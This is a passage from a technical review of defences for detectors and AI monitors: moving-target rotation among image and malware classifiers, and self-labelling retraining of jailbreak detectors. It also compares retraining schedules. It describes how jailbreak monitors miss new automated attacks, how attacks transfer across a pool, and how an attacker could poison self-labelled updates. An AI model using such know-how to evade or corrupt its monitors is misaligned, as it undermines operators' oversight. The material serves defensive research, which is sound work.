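Sengupta and colleagues give the last two worst cases as 76% and 70%. The optimised weights make all three attacks equally effective, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing between them. The optimised rotation improves on the best single network, but it is still a weak defence because it gets seven in ten altered images wrong. On unaltered digits, its accuracy would be 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the best network.

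Rotation did not help more because the attacks transferred. The one aimed at the convolutional network still fooled the other two on 64% of images. Sengupta and colleagues measure this with a score they call differential immunity. For each attack u, it compares the highest and lowest percentages of images on which the attack fools any network n, written eₙᵤ, and then takes the least favourable attack:

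δ = minᵤ (maxₙ eₙᵤ − minₙ eₙᵤ + 1) / (maxₙ eₙᵤ + 1)

A score near 1 means that every attack works on some networks and fails on others. The digit networks scored 0.29, even though their designs were quite different. Six networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, scored 0.34. Optimised rotation between them classified 42% of altered photographs correctly in the worst case, compared with 22% for the best single network. The optimised rotation used only four of the six networks.

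Rotating evenly among models can be worse than not rotating. In another test, Sengupta and colleagues first hardened the three digit-recognition networks by training them on altered images. Based on the error rates they list, the worst-case error would be 20% for the best single network, 23% for even rotation, and about 16% for a roughly 60/40 mix of the best two. They tried the strongest attack on only 20 images, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

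A more serious limitation is that every attack in these tests targeted a single network. *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2019) points out that an attacker who knows a pool of three to six models could build one input that fools them all (attack 3 in the table above).

They addressed this by keeping the models themselves secret. A device such as a car's driver-assistance computer adds random noise to the parameters of the manufacturer's model and retrains it, repeating this to produce a set of new models that exist nowhere else. Making 20 road-sign models took about 45 minutes on a small computing board. The attacker has the original model and its training data but not the new models. On three image datasets, attacks that always fooled the original fooled a single newly trained model only 7% to 17% of the time.

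The device then runs the new models together instead of picking one. It takes the majority answer and treats disagreement as a sign of attack. With 20 models, Song and colleagues detected more than 90% of attacks, up from around 50% with three. In its best settings, the majority answer was correct on 98% of attacks on road signs. On one dataset of everyday objects, the models also disagreed about more than 20% of ordinary images, causing false alarms. Requiring only 60% of the models to agree reduced this to 5–10%.

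Song and colleagues also found a compromise between running one model and running all 20. The device starts with three models chosen at random and adds others one at a time until enough of them agree. When a simple majority was enough, it needed 3.1 models on average and took about 20% of the time needed to run all 20 in parallel. When it required unanimity, it needed 8.4 models and took about 50% of that time. At a 4% false positive rate, early stopping lowered the successful defence rate by only 2.2 percentage points.

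These results depend on the attacks being aimed at the original model. An attacker who knew the procedure could make their own similar set of models and search for inputs that fool most of them.

### Malware detectors

Malware detection is closer to AI monitoring, since a detector must separate harmful cases from harmless ones while an attacker tries to get the harmful ones past it. In *Defending Hardware-based Malware Detectors against Adversarial Attacks*, Kuruvila, Kundu and Basu (2020) trained decision trees and neural networks on 300 malicious and 300 harmless programs. These detectors read a processor's performance counters, which record events such as failed predictions about a program's next step. The attack ran a harmless-looking program alongside the malware to inflate certain counters.

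On 50 new malware samples, the attack reduced the detection rate from 74% to 54% for the decision tree and from 72% to 51% for the neural network. Kuruvila and colleagues then switched at random, at every reading, between two detectors that used different sets of counters. This raised detection to 72% with decision trees and 73% with neural networks. On a different type of processor, with only 15 malware samples, switching raised detection from about 45% to 71–73%, still well below the original 82–84%.

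Switching may not have caused the recovery. One of the two new detectors used none of the counters that the attack was meant to inflate, and it might have done just as well alone. The rotating pair was compared with the original detector, not with either new detector running permanently. A stronger version of the attack also failed against the pair, but it inflated the same counter more and did not target the new detectors.

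Kuruvila and colleagues also calculate that an attacker has a chance of about 1 in 10¹⁸⁶⁴ of guessing which detectors are in the pool. This figure is weak evidence of security, because an attacker does not need to identify the pool to find an input that gets past it.

In their experiments, increasing the pool from two detectors to five reduced detection under attack from 76% to 65.5% for neural networks and from 71% to 61.5% for decision trees, because the additional detectors had to use less informative counters. Using the best detector every other time kept detection at 71.5% for neural networks and 65.8% for decision trees.

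Rashid and Such (2022), in *StratDef*, built a more systematic defence for Android and Windows malware. It works in four steps:

1. Train many candidate detectors of different types, some of them hardened against attacks.
2. Score every candidate under simulated attacks of different strengths.
3. Select either the top scorers or the best detector of each type.
4. Set the probability of using each one, by solving the game, by ranking their scores or by giving all of them equal weight.

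The simulated attackers had the same training data as the defender but did not know which detectors were in use. They trained substitute detectors, found modified malware that evaded them, and tried it on the real system. When every input came from the strongest attacker, the best version of the defence caught 52.6% of the Android malware. Unprotected neural networks caught 7%, and a majority vote among the same pool of detectors caught at most 30%. On Windows, where attackers could add features to a program but not remove any, the best version caught all the malware. Equal weights gave the worst results of the three methods.

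More of the improvement seems to come from choosing good detectors than from switching between them. Single hardened detectors also caught more than 50% of the Android malware and more than 90% of the Windows malware. In one Android configuration for the strongest attacker, the solution to the game used a single hardened decision tree 98.6% of the time, so it rarely switched. Rashid and Such also used the same simulated attack datasets to set the probabilities and to measure the results, which probably makes the defence look better than it would against unfamiliar attacks.

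In a separate test that avoided this problem, the attacker knew only the system's verdicts, trained a substitute model to imitate them, and attacked the substitute. On average, 16% of the resulting Android malware evaded the rotating system, and in the worst case 19% did. Both rates were lower than those for the other defences tested. Rotation may have helped by giving the attacker inconsistent verdicts to learn from.

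Rashid and Such also tried raising an alarm whenever any detector in the pool fired. The false positive rate reached 25% on Android, far too high for most services. They did not report results for stricter thresholds on each detector.

*Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023) found that attackers could still evade several rotating malware detectors at high rates.

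### Evasion, overfitting and language-model monitors

All of these experiments tested deliberate evasion. None tested whether rotation helps detectors that have become specialised to a dataset, and the theory gives little reason to expect that it would. Random switching helps by making it harder for an attacker to predict which detector is in use, but ordinary users do not choose their prompts to exploit a particular detector.

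There seems to be no test from 2025 or 2026 that rotates language-model monitors. The closest recent work is *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026), which combines monitors instead of rotating them. It tests twelve small language models as monitors of payments by AI agents, across four model families and three sources of evidence, to find which ones the same attack can fool. It also cites earlier work in which one injected instruction subverted several monitors.

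Rotation will not help much if most of the attacks that beat one monitor also beat the others. A team could test much of this without building a rotating system by running a set of recent jailbreaks through each candidate monitor, recording which monitors miss which attacks, and calculating the best probabilities for choosing each monitor. The team should also let attackers refine prompts against the whole pool, because the older experiments mostly left out attacks designed to beat every member.

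Monitors that use different evidence are the most promising candidates for rotation. Detectors that read different performance counters failed on different attacks, and the same may be true of a probe that reads activations and a guardrail that reads only text. This is a reasonable guess for language models, but nobody appears to have measured it in a rotating system.

### Keeping several monitors working

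Rotation saves computing on each prompt, but the operator still has to store and maintain the whole pool. In the hardware study, the random-number generator that chose between detectors took up less than 1% of the chip area of a pair of decision trees. Adding the second detector roughly doubled the area and power. Rashid and Such found that their system answered about as fast as a single detector and used less memory than voting, partly because it loaded only the detectors it might use.

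Guardrails based on language models are much larger. One with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter. A service that draws from a pool of three for every prompt has to keep all three loaded, which takes about 48 GB. Weekly rotation needs only one in memory at a time, but it gives attackers a week to identify the guardrail in use.

Each monitor also needs its own threshold, because a score of 0.7 may be rare for one monitor and common for another. The operator can use the same harmless examples to set every threshold, but needs somewhat more of them to be confident in all the thresholds at once. For a false positive rate of 0.1%, dividing the allowed 5% chance of error equally among three monitors raises Gao's minimum from 2,995 harmless examples to 4,093.

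Alarm counts also become harder to interpret. If a service with a million prompts a day switches daily between a monitor that flags 1% of prompts and one that flags 0.5%, it will get 10,000 alarms on some days and 5,000 on others. These swings could easily hide a change in the traffic. The operator can solve this by recording which monitor made each decision and tracking each monitor's alarms separately.

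Validation work grows with the number of monitors and the number of attacks. The ImageNet experiment used six networks and six attacks, so it needed 36 error rates. Changing a network would have meant measuring its six error rates again and recalculating the probabilities. Rashid and Such had 60 sets of probabilities for their combinations of datasets, attackers and configurations. A new monitor should also pass a test before it joins the pool. Song and colleagues propose deploying a retrained model only after its accuracy meets the manufacturer's requirement.

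Failing to update some monitors in a pool can reduce the benefit of updating the others. Suppose a new jailbreak gets past all three monitors in a pool, and the operator retrains one of them until it catches the jailbreak 90% of the time. If the other two still miss it, rotating equally among the three catches it only 30% of the time. Until the others catch up, the operator should run the retrained monitor on every prompt, if it still catches the older attacks.

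## Replaying ten months of dated jailbreaks

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Julien Piet and colleagues replayed prompts from 2023 in date order to test how well retraining keeps a monitor up to date with new jailbreaks. At each point, the detector had trained only on earlier prompts, as it would have in a real service.

### Assembling and dating the prompts

The dataset contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from late February to late December 2023. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on whether they worked. Each one is a template into which a user can insert any harmful request. In a popular example, the user told the model to act as ChatGPT in "Developer Mode".

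The website did not record how often people used each template, so Piet and colleagues estimated this from the votes:

1. They collected 188 archived copies of the site and kept 76 templates that work in a single message.
2. They treated the day a template received the most net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) as the day it appeared, and ignored its earlier votes.
3. They filled in the vote counts for days without an archived copy by interpolation.
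4. They drew ten jailbreaks for each day, choosing template i with probability φᵢ / Σⱼφⱼ.

For half of the draws, on average, the weight φᵢ was the template's net vote count, to imitate novices who pick something well known. For the rest, it was how fast that count was rising, to imitate experienced users who follow trends. Negative values counted as zero. Two templates never had a positive weight, so all 3,000 prompts come from the other 74, an average of about 40 each.

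About 900 more jailbreaks come from JailbreakHub, a collection of prompts from Discord, Reddit and two prompt-sharing sites. Its labels were too unreliable for training, so Piet and colleagues sorted 2,674 distinct prompts with keyword searches and by hand. They kept about a third and discarded role-play stories written for a single purpose, harmful requests with no jailbreak, and borderline cases. They then put a different harmful request into each template so a detector could not succeed by memorising the requests.

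The harmless prompts come from WildChat, a log of real chatbot conversations. Piet and colleagues ran them all through a Mistral language model, read the 1,200 prompts that produced toxic replies, and found that 54 were jailbreaks.

The task is probably easier than monitoring real traffic. Nearly all the jailbreaks come from two sources and all the harmless prompts from a third, a pattern that creates dataset shortcuts. Removing the borderline prompts also removed many of the hardest cases. A shortcut would raise every detector's score and also make self-labelling look safer than it is, because a detector that recognised the source would keep giving the right labels even as the jailbreaks changed.

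### The self-labelling loop

Piet and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, as a detector that reads only the user's prompt. The loop works as follows:

1. People label all the prompts from the first month, and the first detector trains on them.
2. The detector scores every prompt that arrives during the next week.
3. The system stores the detector's verdict on each prompt as its label, without any human check.
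4. It adds the week's prompts and labels to all the earlier training data.
5. A new detector trains on the enlarged dataset.
6. The new detector takes over for the following week, and the process repeats from step 2.

If D₀ is the first month of human-labelled data and fₜ is the detector after t weekly updates, then

fₜ = Train(D₀ ∪ W₁ ∪ … ∪ Wₜ), where Wₛ = {(x, fₛ₋₁(x)) : x arrived in week s}

Every label after the first month therefore comes from the detector that was running at the time. The researchers do have the true labels, so they can also use the scores from step 2 to measure how well the detector performs on prompts it has not yet trained on.

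Piet and colleagues compared this loop with keeping the first month's detector unchanged and with retraining every week on the true labels, as if people had labelled every prompt. They consider the second option infeasible for a real service and use it to show the best that retraining could achieve.

### Results with a month of labelled data

The table gives true positive rates at two false positive rates, first for the whole test period and then for its last month.

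| | Whole period, 1% | Whole period, 0.1% | Last month, 1% | Last month, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 98.0% ± 2.0 | 95.8% ± 2.0 | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Weekly, true labels | 99.8% ± 0.03 | 99.7% ± 0.03 | not given | not given |
| Weekly, self-labels | 99.8% ± 0.04 | 99.7% ± 0.06 | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Monthly, self-labels | not given | not given | 99.7% | 99.7% |

At the 0.1% setting, the unchanged detector missed 42 of every 1,000 jailbreaks. Both kinds of weekly retraining reduced this to 3. Human labels after the first month brought no measurable benefit.

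The margins of error come from ten runs with different random seeds. The unchanged detector varied much more between runs than the retrained ones did. At a 0.1% false positive rate, the 3.9-point improvement is about twice its margin of error, so retraining very likely helped. At 1%, the margin of error runs from 96% to 100%, and the evidence for any benefit is weak. The 0.1% result also depends on very few prompts, about 20 of 19,650.

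The share of jailbreaks that the unchanged detector missed rose slowly, from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. It still caught most of them at the end, which suggests that the later templates had a lot in common with those from the first month.

PromptGuard, a ready-made detector from Meta, caught 86.9% of the jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate. It is a much smaller model and was not trained on these sources, so this comparison shows little about the value of retraining.

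### When self-labelling made detection worse

Self-labelling worked much less well when people labelled only the first week. The self-labelled detector then could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%, so Piet and colleagues reported results at 0.3% instead. They also varied the time between updates.

| Retraining | Labels | True positives at 1% | True positives at 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | First week only | 98.0% | 95.5% |
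| Weekly | True | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Monthly | True | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Every two months | True | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Weekly | Self | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| Monthly | Self | 96.7% | 95.6% |
| Every two months | Self | 96.3% | 95.5% |

At the 1% setting, every self-labelled detector did worse than the one that was never retrained. At 0.3%, weekly self-labelling gained 1.8 points, but retraining every two months gained nothing. A team could therefore reach opposite conclusions about weekly self-labelling depending on its threshold.

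The retraining interval hardly mattered with true labels, but with self-labels, detection fell as the interval grew, presumably because each detector had to label prompts that differed more from its training data. After a full month of human labels, however, the last-month results in the earlier table show no difference between weekly and monthly self-labelling, so a good starting detector seems to make the interval less important. Piet and colleagues tried only fixed intervals, so they could not tell whether retraining in response to a signal would have worked as well with fewer updates.

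They also tried to save computing by retraining only on the prompts the detector was least certain about. Detection at a 1% false positive rate fell from 99.8% with all the data to 97.8% with the most uncertain half or quarter, and to 96.8% with the most uncertain tenth. All three are below the 98.0% the detector achieved without retraining. Choosing uncertain cases makes sense when people supply the labels, because a correct label adds most in those cases, but when the detector supplies the labels, it fills the training set with the cases the detector is most likely to have mislabeled.

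Cheaper detectors had a similar problem. The table gives true positive rates at a 1% false positive rate after a month of human labels.

| Detector | No retraining | Weekly, true labels | Weekly, self-labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, fine-tuned | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| TinyLlama, about a third of the size | 93.5% | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| New output layer on an unchanged Llama 3B | 96.4% | 99.9% | 95.6% |

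With true labels, both lower-compute detectors were about as good as the full one, so they could learn the later jailbreaks. They didn't learn them from their own labels, probably because they made more errors at the start and then trained on those errors. The version with a new output layer is the most relevant to probes because that layer, like a probe, is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations. It had the best result in the table when retrained on true labels, but retraining it on its own labels made it worse than not retraining it.

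Piet and colleagues ran each of these variations only once. The unchanged detector varied enough in the main experiment that differences as small as 97.5% against 98.0% could be due to chance. But self-labelling fell well short of true labels with less initial data, with longer intervals and with both cheaper detectors, and chance is unlikely to explain all of these results.

### Why self-labels can follow slow drift

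A detector can learn from its own labels. Suppose prompts differ in one measurable feature, with a value of 0 for harmless prompts and 10 for jailbreaks, and training puts the boundary halfway between them, at 5. In the first week, the jailbreaks move to 6. The detector still labels them correctly, and retraining on those labels moves the boundary to 3. In the second week, the jailbreaks move to 4. The retrained detector catches them all, but the original would miss them because its boundary is still at 5.

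If the operator retrains only every two weeks, the original detector labels the second week's jailbreaks as harmless, and the next detector trains on those wrong labels.

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved a general version of this for linear classifiers. Let ρ be the furthest that examples move between one round and the next, and let 1/R be the margin, the gap that training tries to keep between the boundary and the examples. If ρ is smaller than 1/R, then

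new loss ≤ 2/(1 − ρR) × old loss + α* + sampling error

Here the loss counts examples on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and α* is the loss of the best possible classifier on the new data. The multiplier is near 2 when the movement ρ is small and grows without limit as ρ approaches the margin.

Even with a multiplier of 2, the guaranteed limit on the loss can double every round. Kumar and colleagues constructed a case where the loss does grow exponentially, so a better proof would not remove the problem without further assumptions about the data. The formula therefore gives no useful guarantee over the roughly 39 weekly rounds of the jailbreak replay. The good results with a full month of labels show that the replayed prompts were far from the worst case.

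Kumar and colleagues also tested self-labelling on images of handwritten digits. They trained a network on labelled digits rotated by up to 5 degrees, then tested it on digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. Without adapting, the network read 31.9% of them correctly. Self-labelling the most rotated digits directly raised this to 33.0%, while self-labelling gradually through the angles in between raised it to 87.9%.

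In another version of the test, they left out the angles in between and gradually replaced nearly upright digits with digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. Self-labelling reached only 33.5%, because each new image was still very different from anything the network could read. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) also attributes such failures to a large shift between two steps, which spoils the labels passed from one to the next.

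This second test matters for jailbreaks because a new attack does not have to develop out of an old one. If an unfamiliar attack makes up 1% of a service's jailbreaks one week and 2% the next, the traffic as a whole changes slowly, but the detector has no similar examples to compare the attack with. Self-labelling requires new examples to resemble old ones, so a gradual change in the overall mixture is not enough.

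A detector trained on its own labels can also fit them perfectly without changing at all. Kumar and colleagues found that this training needs regularisation, constraints that stop a model from just becoming more confident in its old boundary. In a separate comparison on the rotated digits, accuracy was 83.8% with regularisation and 45.8% without it.

### Unfamiliar automated attacks

To test the detector on a sudden change, Piet and colleagues used two automated attack methods, GCG and AutoDAN, that do not appear in the dataset. Both search for text that makes a model comply with harmful requests, and the text GCG finds often looks like nonsense. The researchers generated 24 pieces of attack text with GCG and 32 with AutoDAN, then combined each with 50 harmful requests to make 1,200 GCG prompts and 1,600 AutoDAN prompts. About three quarters of each set got a harmful answer from the target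 model.

The self-labelled detector caught 12% of the GCG prompts and 9% of the AutoDAN prompts. Among the prompts that got a harmful answer, it caught 14% and 10%.

Piet and colleagues did not continue the loop with these prompts, but the first step is easy to work out. If all 1,600 AutoDAN prompts arrived in one week, the detector would label about 1,460 of them harmless and add them to its training data. The next detector would learn from roughly ten wrong labels for every correct one, and would probably catch even fewer of these prompts. Retraining more often would not help, because most of the first labels would already be wrong.

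### Testing what a prompt does

Piet and colleagues designed a second check for attacks like these. It ignores the wording of a prompt and tests whether the prompt works as a reusable jailbreak:

1. OpenAI's moderation tool checks the model's reply, and only prompts that led to a harmful reply go further.
2. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, separates the prompt into a template and a harmful request. It did this correctly 95% of the time.
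3. The system puts ten other harmful requests into the template, each for a different type of harm, and sends the results to a small Mistral model.
4. If the replies contain at least five different types of harm, the system flags the template as a jailbreak.

The number of types of harm matters because some prompts produce a harmful reply without containing a reusable jailbreak. A long violent story, for example, may get the same violent continuation whatever request the system inserts. All ten replies then show one type of harm, well below the threshold of five.

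This check needs no training or human labels, and its performance stayed constant over the ten months. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had led to harmful replies and 81.5% of all attempts. It did worse than the self-labelled detector on familiar jailbreaks but much better on the two new attacks, catching 79% of the successful GCG prompts and 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts. Most of its remaining misses happened because GPT-4o-mini could not separate the request from attack text that made little sense.

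Adding the check to the self-labelled detector raised detection on the main dataset only from 99.8% to 99.9%, while false positives rose from 1% to 1.1%. The check is mainly useful for warning that new kinds of jailbreak have appeared. Piet and colleagues think its false positive rate may be too high for automatic retraining, and suggest passing what it finds to analysts, who can add confirmed examples to the training data. The check needs up to ten extra model replies for each suspicious prompt, and because it waits for a harmful reply, it cannot stop the first successful attack.

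*GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that uses a check on replies to update its prompt detector automatically. The detector compares new prompts with a store of known attacks. When it misses an attack that the reply check catches, the system adds that attack to the store. Starting from an empty store, the detector caught 80% of a mixed set of jailbreaks after the system had processed about 90 attack prompts. It caught almost all attacks built from fixed templates, but did much worse on TAP and PAIR, which use a language model to rewrite each prompt repeatedly. Labels from a separate check avoid the detector's blind spots, but detection still depends on future attacks resembling the stored ones.

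Another option is to monitor a series of prompts for signs of a new attack method. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured how unusual each prompt's internal activations were compared with those from every known attack method. Their main detector averages these scores over the last ten prompts and raises an alarm if even the best-matching known method fits poorly three times in a row. It detected 46% of the unseen sources, and a version that accumulates evidence over the whole series detected 65%. An operator could pause self-labelling when such an alarm is raised. But the series contained only attack prompts, and an operator would first have to separate those from ordinary traffic, which is hardest when the attack is new.

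### Rare attacks and longer periods

About one in six prompts in the jailbreak replay is a jailbreak, which makes self-labelling safer than it would be on most services. A detector that catches 99.7% of jailbreaks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless prompts would be right about more than 99% of the prompts it labels as jailbreaks in the replay. If only one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, about half of the prompts the same detector added to the training data as jailbreaks would be harmless.

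Something similar has already happened in malware detection. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) describes DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector that updated itself with its own labels. When other researchers tested it with a realistic proportion of malware, its performance dropped suddenly as it trained on its own labeling errors, a problem researchers call self-poisoning.

Alam and colleagues tried to prevent this by retraining the detector every month on only the predictions it was confident about. They set separate confidence thresholds for malware and harmless programs because drift reduces confidence in malware more. They replayed five dated collections. The table gives average monthly F1 scores for detectors built with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate, so it is high only when both are high.

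| Collection | Test period | No retraining | Self-labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android apps (Drebin) | 18 months | 44.9 | 57.1 | 68.3 |
| Android apps (APIGraph) | 5.5 years | 66.5 | 73.2 | 85.5 |
| Windows programs (BODMAS) | 6 months | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Windows programs (EMBER) | 11 months | 92.3 | 93.5 | 93.1 |
| PDF files | 6 weeks | 97.9 | 98.6 | 99.2 |

Retraining on self-labels worked as well, or nearly as well, as retraining on true labels for the Windows and PDF collections, where the unchanged detector was already good. For the Android collections, where drift was strong, self-labels gave only about a third to a half of the improvement that true labels gave. In the jailbreak replay, as in the Windows collections, the unchanged detector stayed above 94%.

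Ten months may also be too short for self-poisoning to appear. On the 5.5-year Android collection, an older self-labelling method called Insomnia performed steadily for about two years and then got sharply worse. Over a period that long, the jailbreak loop would need more and more compute, because it keeps all its earlier data and its training set grows every week.

### Attacks since 2023

All the jailbreaks in the replay are from 2023. Piet and colleagues excluded attacks spread over a conversation or written for a single request. They also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to get around it. An attacker who did know could find jailbreaks that the detector labels harmless and send many of them, so that each update made the detector miss more jailbreaks. The correct label for a given prompt never changed, so the replay covers virtual drift but not changes in a developer's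 rules.

Nobody seems to have published a similar replay with later jailbreaks. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) notes that the usual guardrail benchmarks stay largely fixed while new jailbreaks appear. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested a guardrail on successive waves of new attacks. The guardrail typically adapted within two updates, but the waves had no calendar dates, so the experiment cannot show how often an operator would need to retrain. The chatbot conversations in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) do have dates, and the toxicity and complexity of users' messages stayed broadly stable over time. That fits with slow drift, but a new jailbreak can be as toxic and complex as an old one and still get past a detector.

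More recent evidence on timing comes from neighbouring fields. *DriftGuard* (2026) tested filters for toxic posts as the posts changed over time. Filters caught more toxic posts when updates focused on difficult examples than when they used a random balanced sample or when there was no update. *DRIFT* (2026) tested detectors of web addresses generated by malware, using data up to 2025. Detectors trained on 2023 data had low error rates at first but got much worse within one or two years, so yearly retraining brought only short-lived improvements. Malware authors change their programs to avoid detection. If jailbreak writers did the same, a detector could go out of date faster than the 2023 replay suggests.

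## Experiments comparing retraining schedules

The jailbreak replay did not settle whether operators should retrain on a fixed schedule or wait for a signal. Common advice is to do both. According to Glerean's *Fundamentals of Secure AI Systems with Personal Data*, a training book for the European Data Protection Board, many organisations retrain a model fully every month or year and make smaller updates in between if something urgent comes up.

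Small updates are faster but can cause forgetting, as the book's chapter *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* explains. Full retraining takes more computing but avoids biases that build up over many small updates. Because some systems start an update automatically when a warning signal appears, Glerean stresses tracking model versions so that the team can return to an earlier one. This advice is sensible, but it is based on common practice, not on an experiment comparing schedules.

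### Three rules with the same budget

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compares retraining schedules in 3,933 simulated runs. In each run, a simple linear classifier labels one example at a time and receives the correct label immediately afterwards. A rule then determines whether to start retraining. Each run allows at most 5, 10 or 20 retrains. In the main tests, training and releasing a new model takes 11, 105 or 520 steps. The old model stays in use in the meantime, and no other retrain can start.

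The synthetic data consist of 10,000 examples, and the correct labels start to change at step 5,000. The change is either abrupt, gradual (spread over 1,000 steps) or recurring (switching back and forth every 1,000 steps). Dasari also used two real datasets, one of network traffic that may be malicious and one of loans that may default. These runs are only partly realistic because Dasari added the same three kinds of artificial change to the real data.

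Periodic retraining spaces a fixed number of retrains evenly across the run, whatever the error rate. With 20 retrains in 10,000 steps, it retrains the model every 500 steps.

The error-threshold rule retrains the classifier when its error rate over the last 200 predictions exceeds a limit. On the synthetic data, the limit was 27%, and the error rate before the change was about 24%.

The third rule uses ADWIN, a change detector introduced by Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*. It adjusts how far back it looks, so the operator doesn't have to guess how quickly the data will change. It works as follows:

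1. Keep a list of recent predictions, recording 1 for each error and 0 for each correct answer.
2. Split the list into an older and a newer part, trying different split points.
3. Compare the error rates of the two parts.
4. If they differ by more than chance would plausibly explain, report a change and drop the older part.

Dasari started a retrain whenever ADWIN reported a change, if the budget allowed. In the detector's original form, the difference in step 4 has to exceed

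ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / 2m ), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here n₀ and n₁ are the lengths of the two parts, n is their sum, and δ sets how readily the detector reports a change. Dasari used δ = 0.002 and a window of 500 predictions on the synthetic data.

### Results with and without continuous updates

Dasari ran every rule both with a classifier that stays frozen between full retrains and with one that also makes a small update after every example.

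The choice of retraining rule hardly mattered when the classifier was also updated continuously. On the synthetic data, accuracy after the change was between 77.1% and 77.4% for all three rules and for never retraining. On the real data, all three rules were within 1.3 points of never retraining. The small updates had already adapted the classifier by the time a full retrain started.

With a frozen classifier, the rules gave very different results. The table shows accuracy after the change, averaged over budgets and delays.

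| | Periodic | Error threshold | ADWIN | No retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, abrupt | 70.3% | 61.8% | 61.4% | 48.9% |
| Synthetic, gradual | 71.2% | 61.4% | 55.2% | 50.1% |
| Synthetic, recurring | 56.0% | 60.1% | 57.8% | 52.5% |
| Network traffic, all changes | 84.4% | 75.8% | 71.2% | 28.7% |
| Loans, all changes | 70.4% | 66.7% | 69.2% | 48.9% |

In the synthetic data, periodic retraining clearly did best on abrupt and gradual changes, by 9 to 16 points. The error threshold did best on recurring changes, but its lead of about four points could be due to chance. If the lead is real, it is probably because the threshold tended to trigger retraining soon after each switch, while a fixed schedule does so only by luck.

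The results on real data are less certain because Dasari had only three versions of each stream. The frozen classifier's 28.7% on network traffic is also much worse than guessing, which suggests the change reversed the meaning of some features. Few monitors are likely to face drift that severe, so the benefit of retraining them will usually be smaller.

### Why the triggers failed

The error threshold wasted most of its retraining budget on false alarms. With the shortest delay and a frozen classifier, it used an average of 11.7 retrains before the change. This equals the average of the three budgets, so it had no retrains left after the change.

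The threshold was too close to the normal error rate. An average over 200 predictions varies by chance, and at an error rate of 23.8% its standard deviation is √(0.238 × 0.762 / 200), or about 3 points. The threshold of 27% was about one standard deviation above normal, so chance alone would push the average over it roughly one time in eight. Dasari had chosen this threshold because it caused at most one false alarm in trial runs, but the results were very different with other random data. Of three early runs with a budget of five retrains, two used all five before the change and one used all five after it.

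ADWIN, by contrast, raised too few alarms. When it compares two halves of a 500-prediction window, it raises an alarm only if their error rates differ by at least 23.5 points. If the error rate rises steadily from 24% to 50% over 1,000 steps, the two halves differ by at most 6.5 points. In Dasari's runs with gradual change and a frozen classifier, ADWIN used only 30% of its budget. Even an abrupt jump from 24% to 50% would exceed the threshold by less than three points, which may explain why ADWIN missed some abrupt changes completely.

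Increasing the delay from its shortest setting to 520 steps raised the error threshold's accuracy after an abrupt change from 49.3% to 71.7%. The longer delay forced a wait between retrains, so the error threshold triggered an average of 3.7 before the change and had enough budget left for 4.2 afterwards. Periodic retraining's accuracy fell by less than a percentage point between the same two delays and averaged 70.3%. The error threshold therefore did about as well as periodic retraining when the delay kept it from triggering repeatedly. A minimum gap between retrains might have removed much of periodic retraining's advantage on abrupt changes, but Dasari did not test such a gap separately.

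The simulations also penalize early alarms unusually heavily, because nothing changes in the synthetic data before step 5,000 and any earlier retrain is wasted. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), a study of how to respond to drift, notes that its own data were already drifting before the deliberate change, so an early retrain was not necessarily a mistake. The same is likely true of a live service.

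### When a new model takes longer than the interval

A schedule can also fail because each new model takes too long to train and release. With 20 retrains over 10,000 steps, one is due every 500 steps. If training and release take 520 steps, the retrain that starts at step 500 finishes at step 1,020, so the system skips the one due at step 1,000 and starts the next at step 1,500. It continues to skip every second retrain and starts 10 instead of 20.

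More generally, if P is the planned interval and L is the delay, the actual interval is

P × ⌈L/P⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. A team that plans to retrain a monitor weekly but needs eight days to train, test and release it will therefore manage only one retrain every two weeks.

The system could easily avoid this loss by starting each retrain as soon as the last one finished, which would fit 19 retrains into the same 10,000 steps. It could also train two models at once, using more compute.

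Losing half the retrains did less damage than one might expect. Between the shortest and longest delays, the average accuracy of periodic retraining fell by less than a point for abrupt and gradual changes and by 4.9 points for recurring ones. These averages include the smaller budgets, whose longer intervals left enough time for each retrain, so the loss may have been larger with a budget of 20.

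### Malware studies that favour triggers

Two studies of Android malware found that using triggers to decide when to retrain could greatly reduce the amount of retraining with little loss of accuracy. Both sorted samples from five malware families by date and split them into batches of 50. The classifiers had to tell one family from another, which is a different and probably easier task than separating malware from harmless programs.

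Mishra and Stamp (2025), in *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware*, compared three schedules. The first used a single model trained on the oldest batch, the second trained a new model on every batch, and the third trained one only after detecting drift. To detect drift, they grouped the samples in each pair of neighbouring batches into clusters and measured how compact and well separated the clusters were. A large change in this measure from one pair to the next triggered retraining. The triggered schedule trained 256 models, 39% fewer than the 423 needed to retrain on every batch, and its accuracy was on average less than 1% lower.

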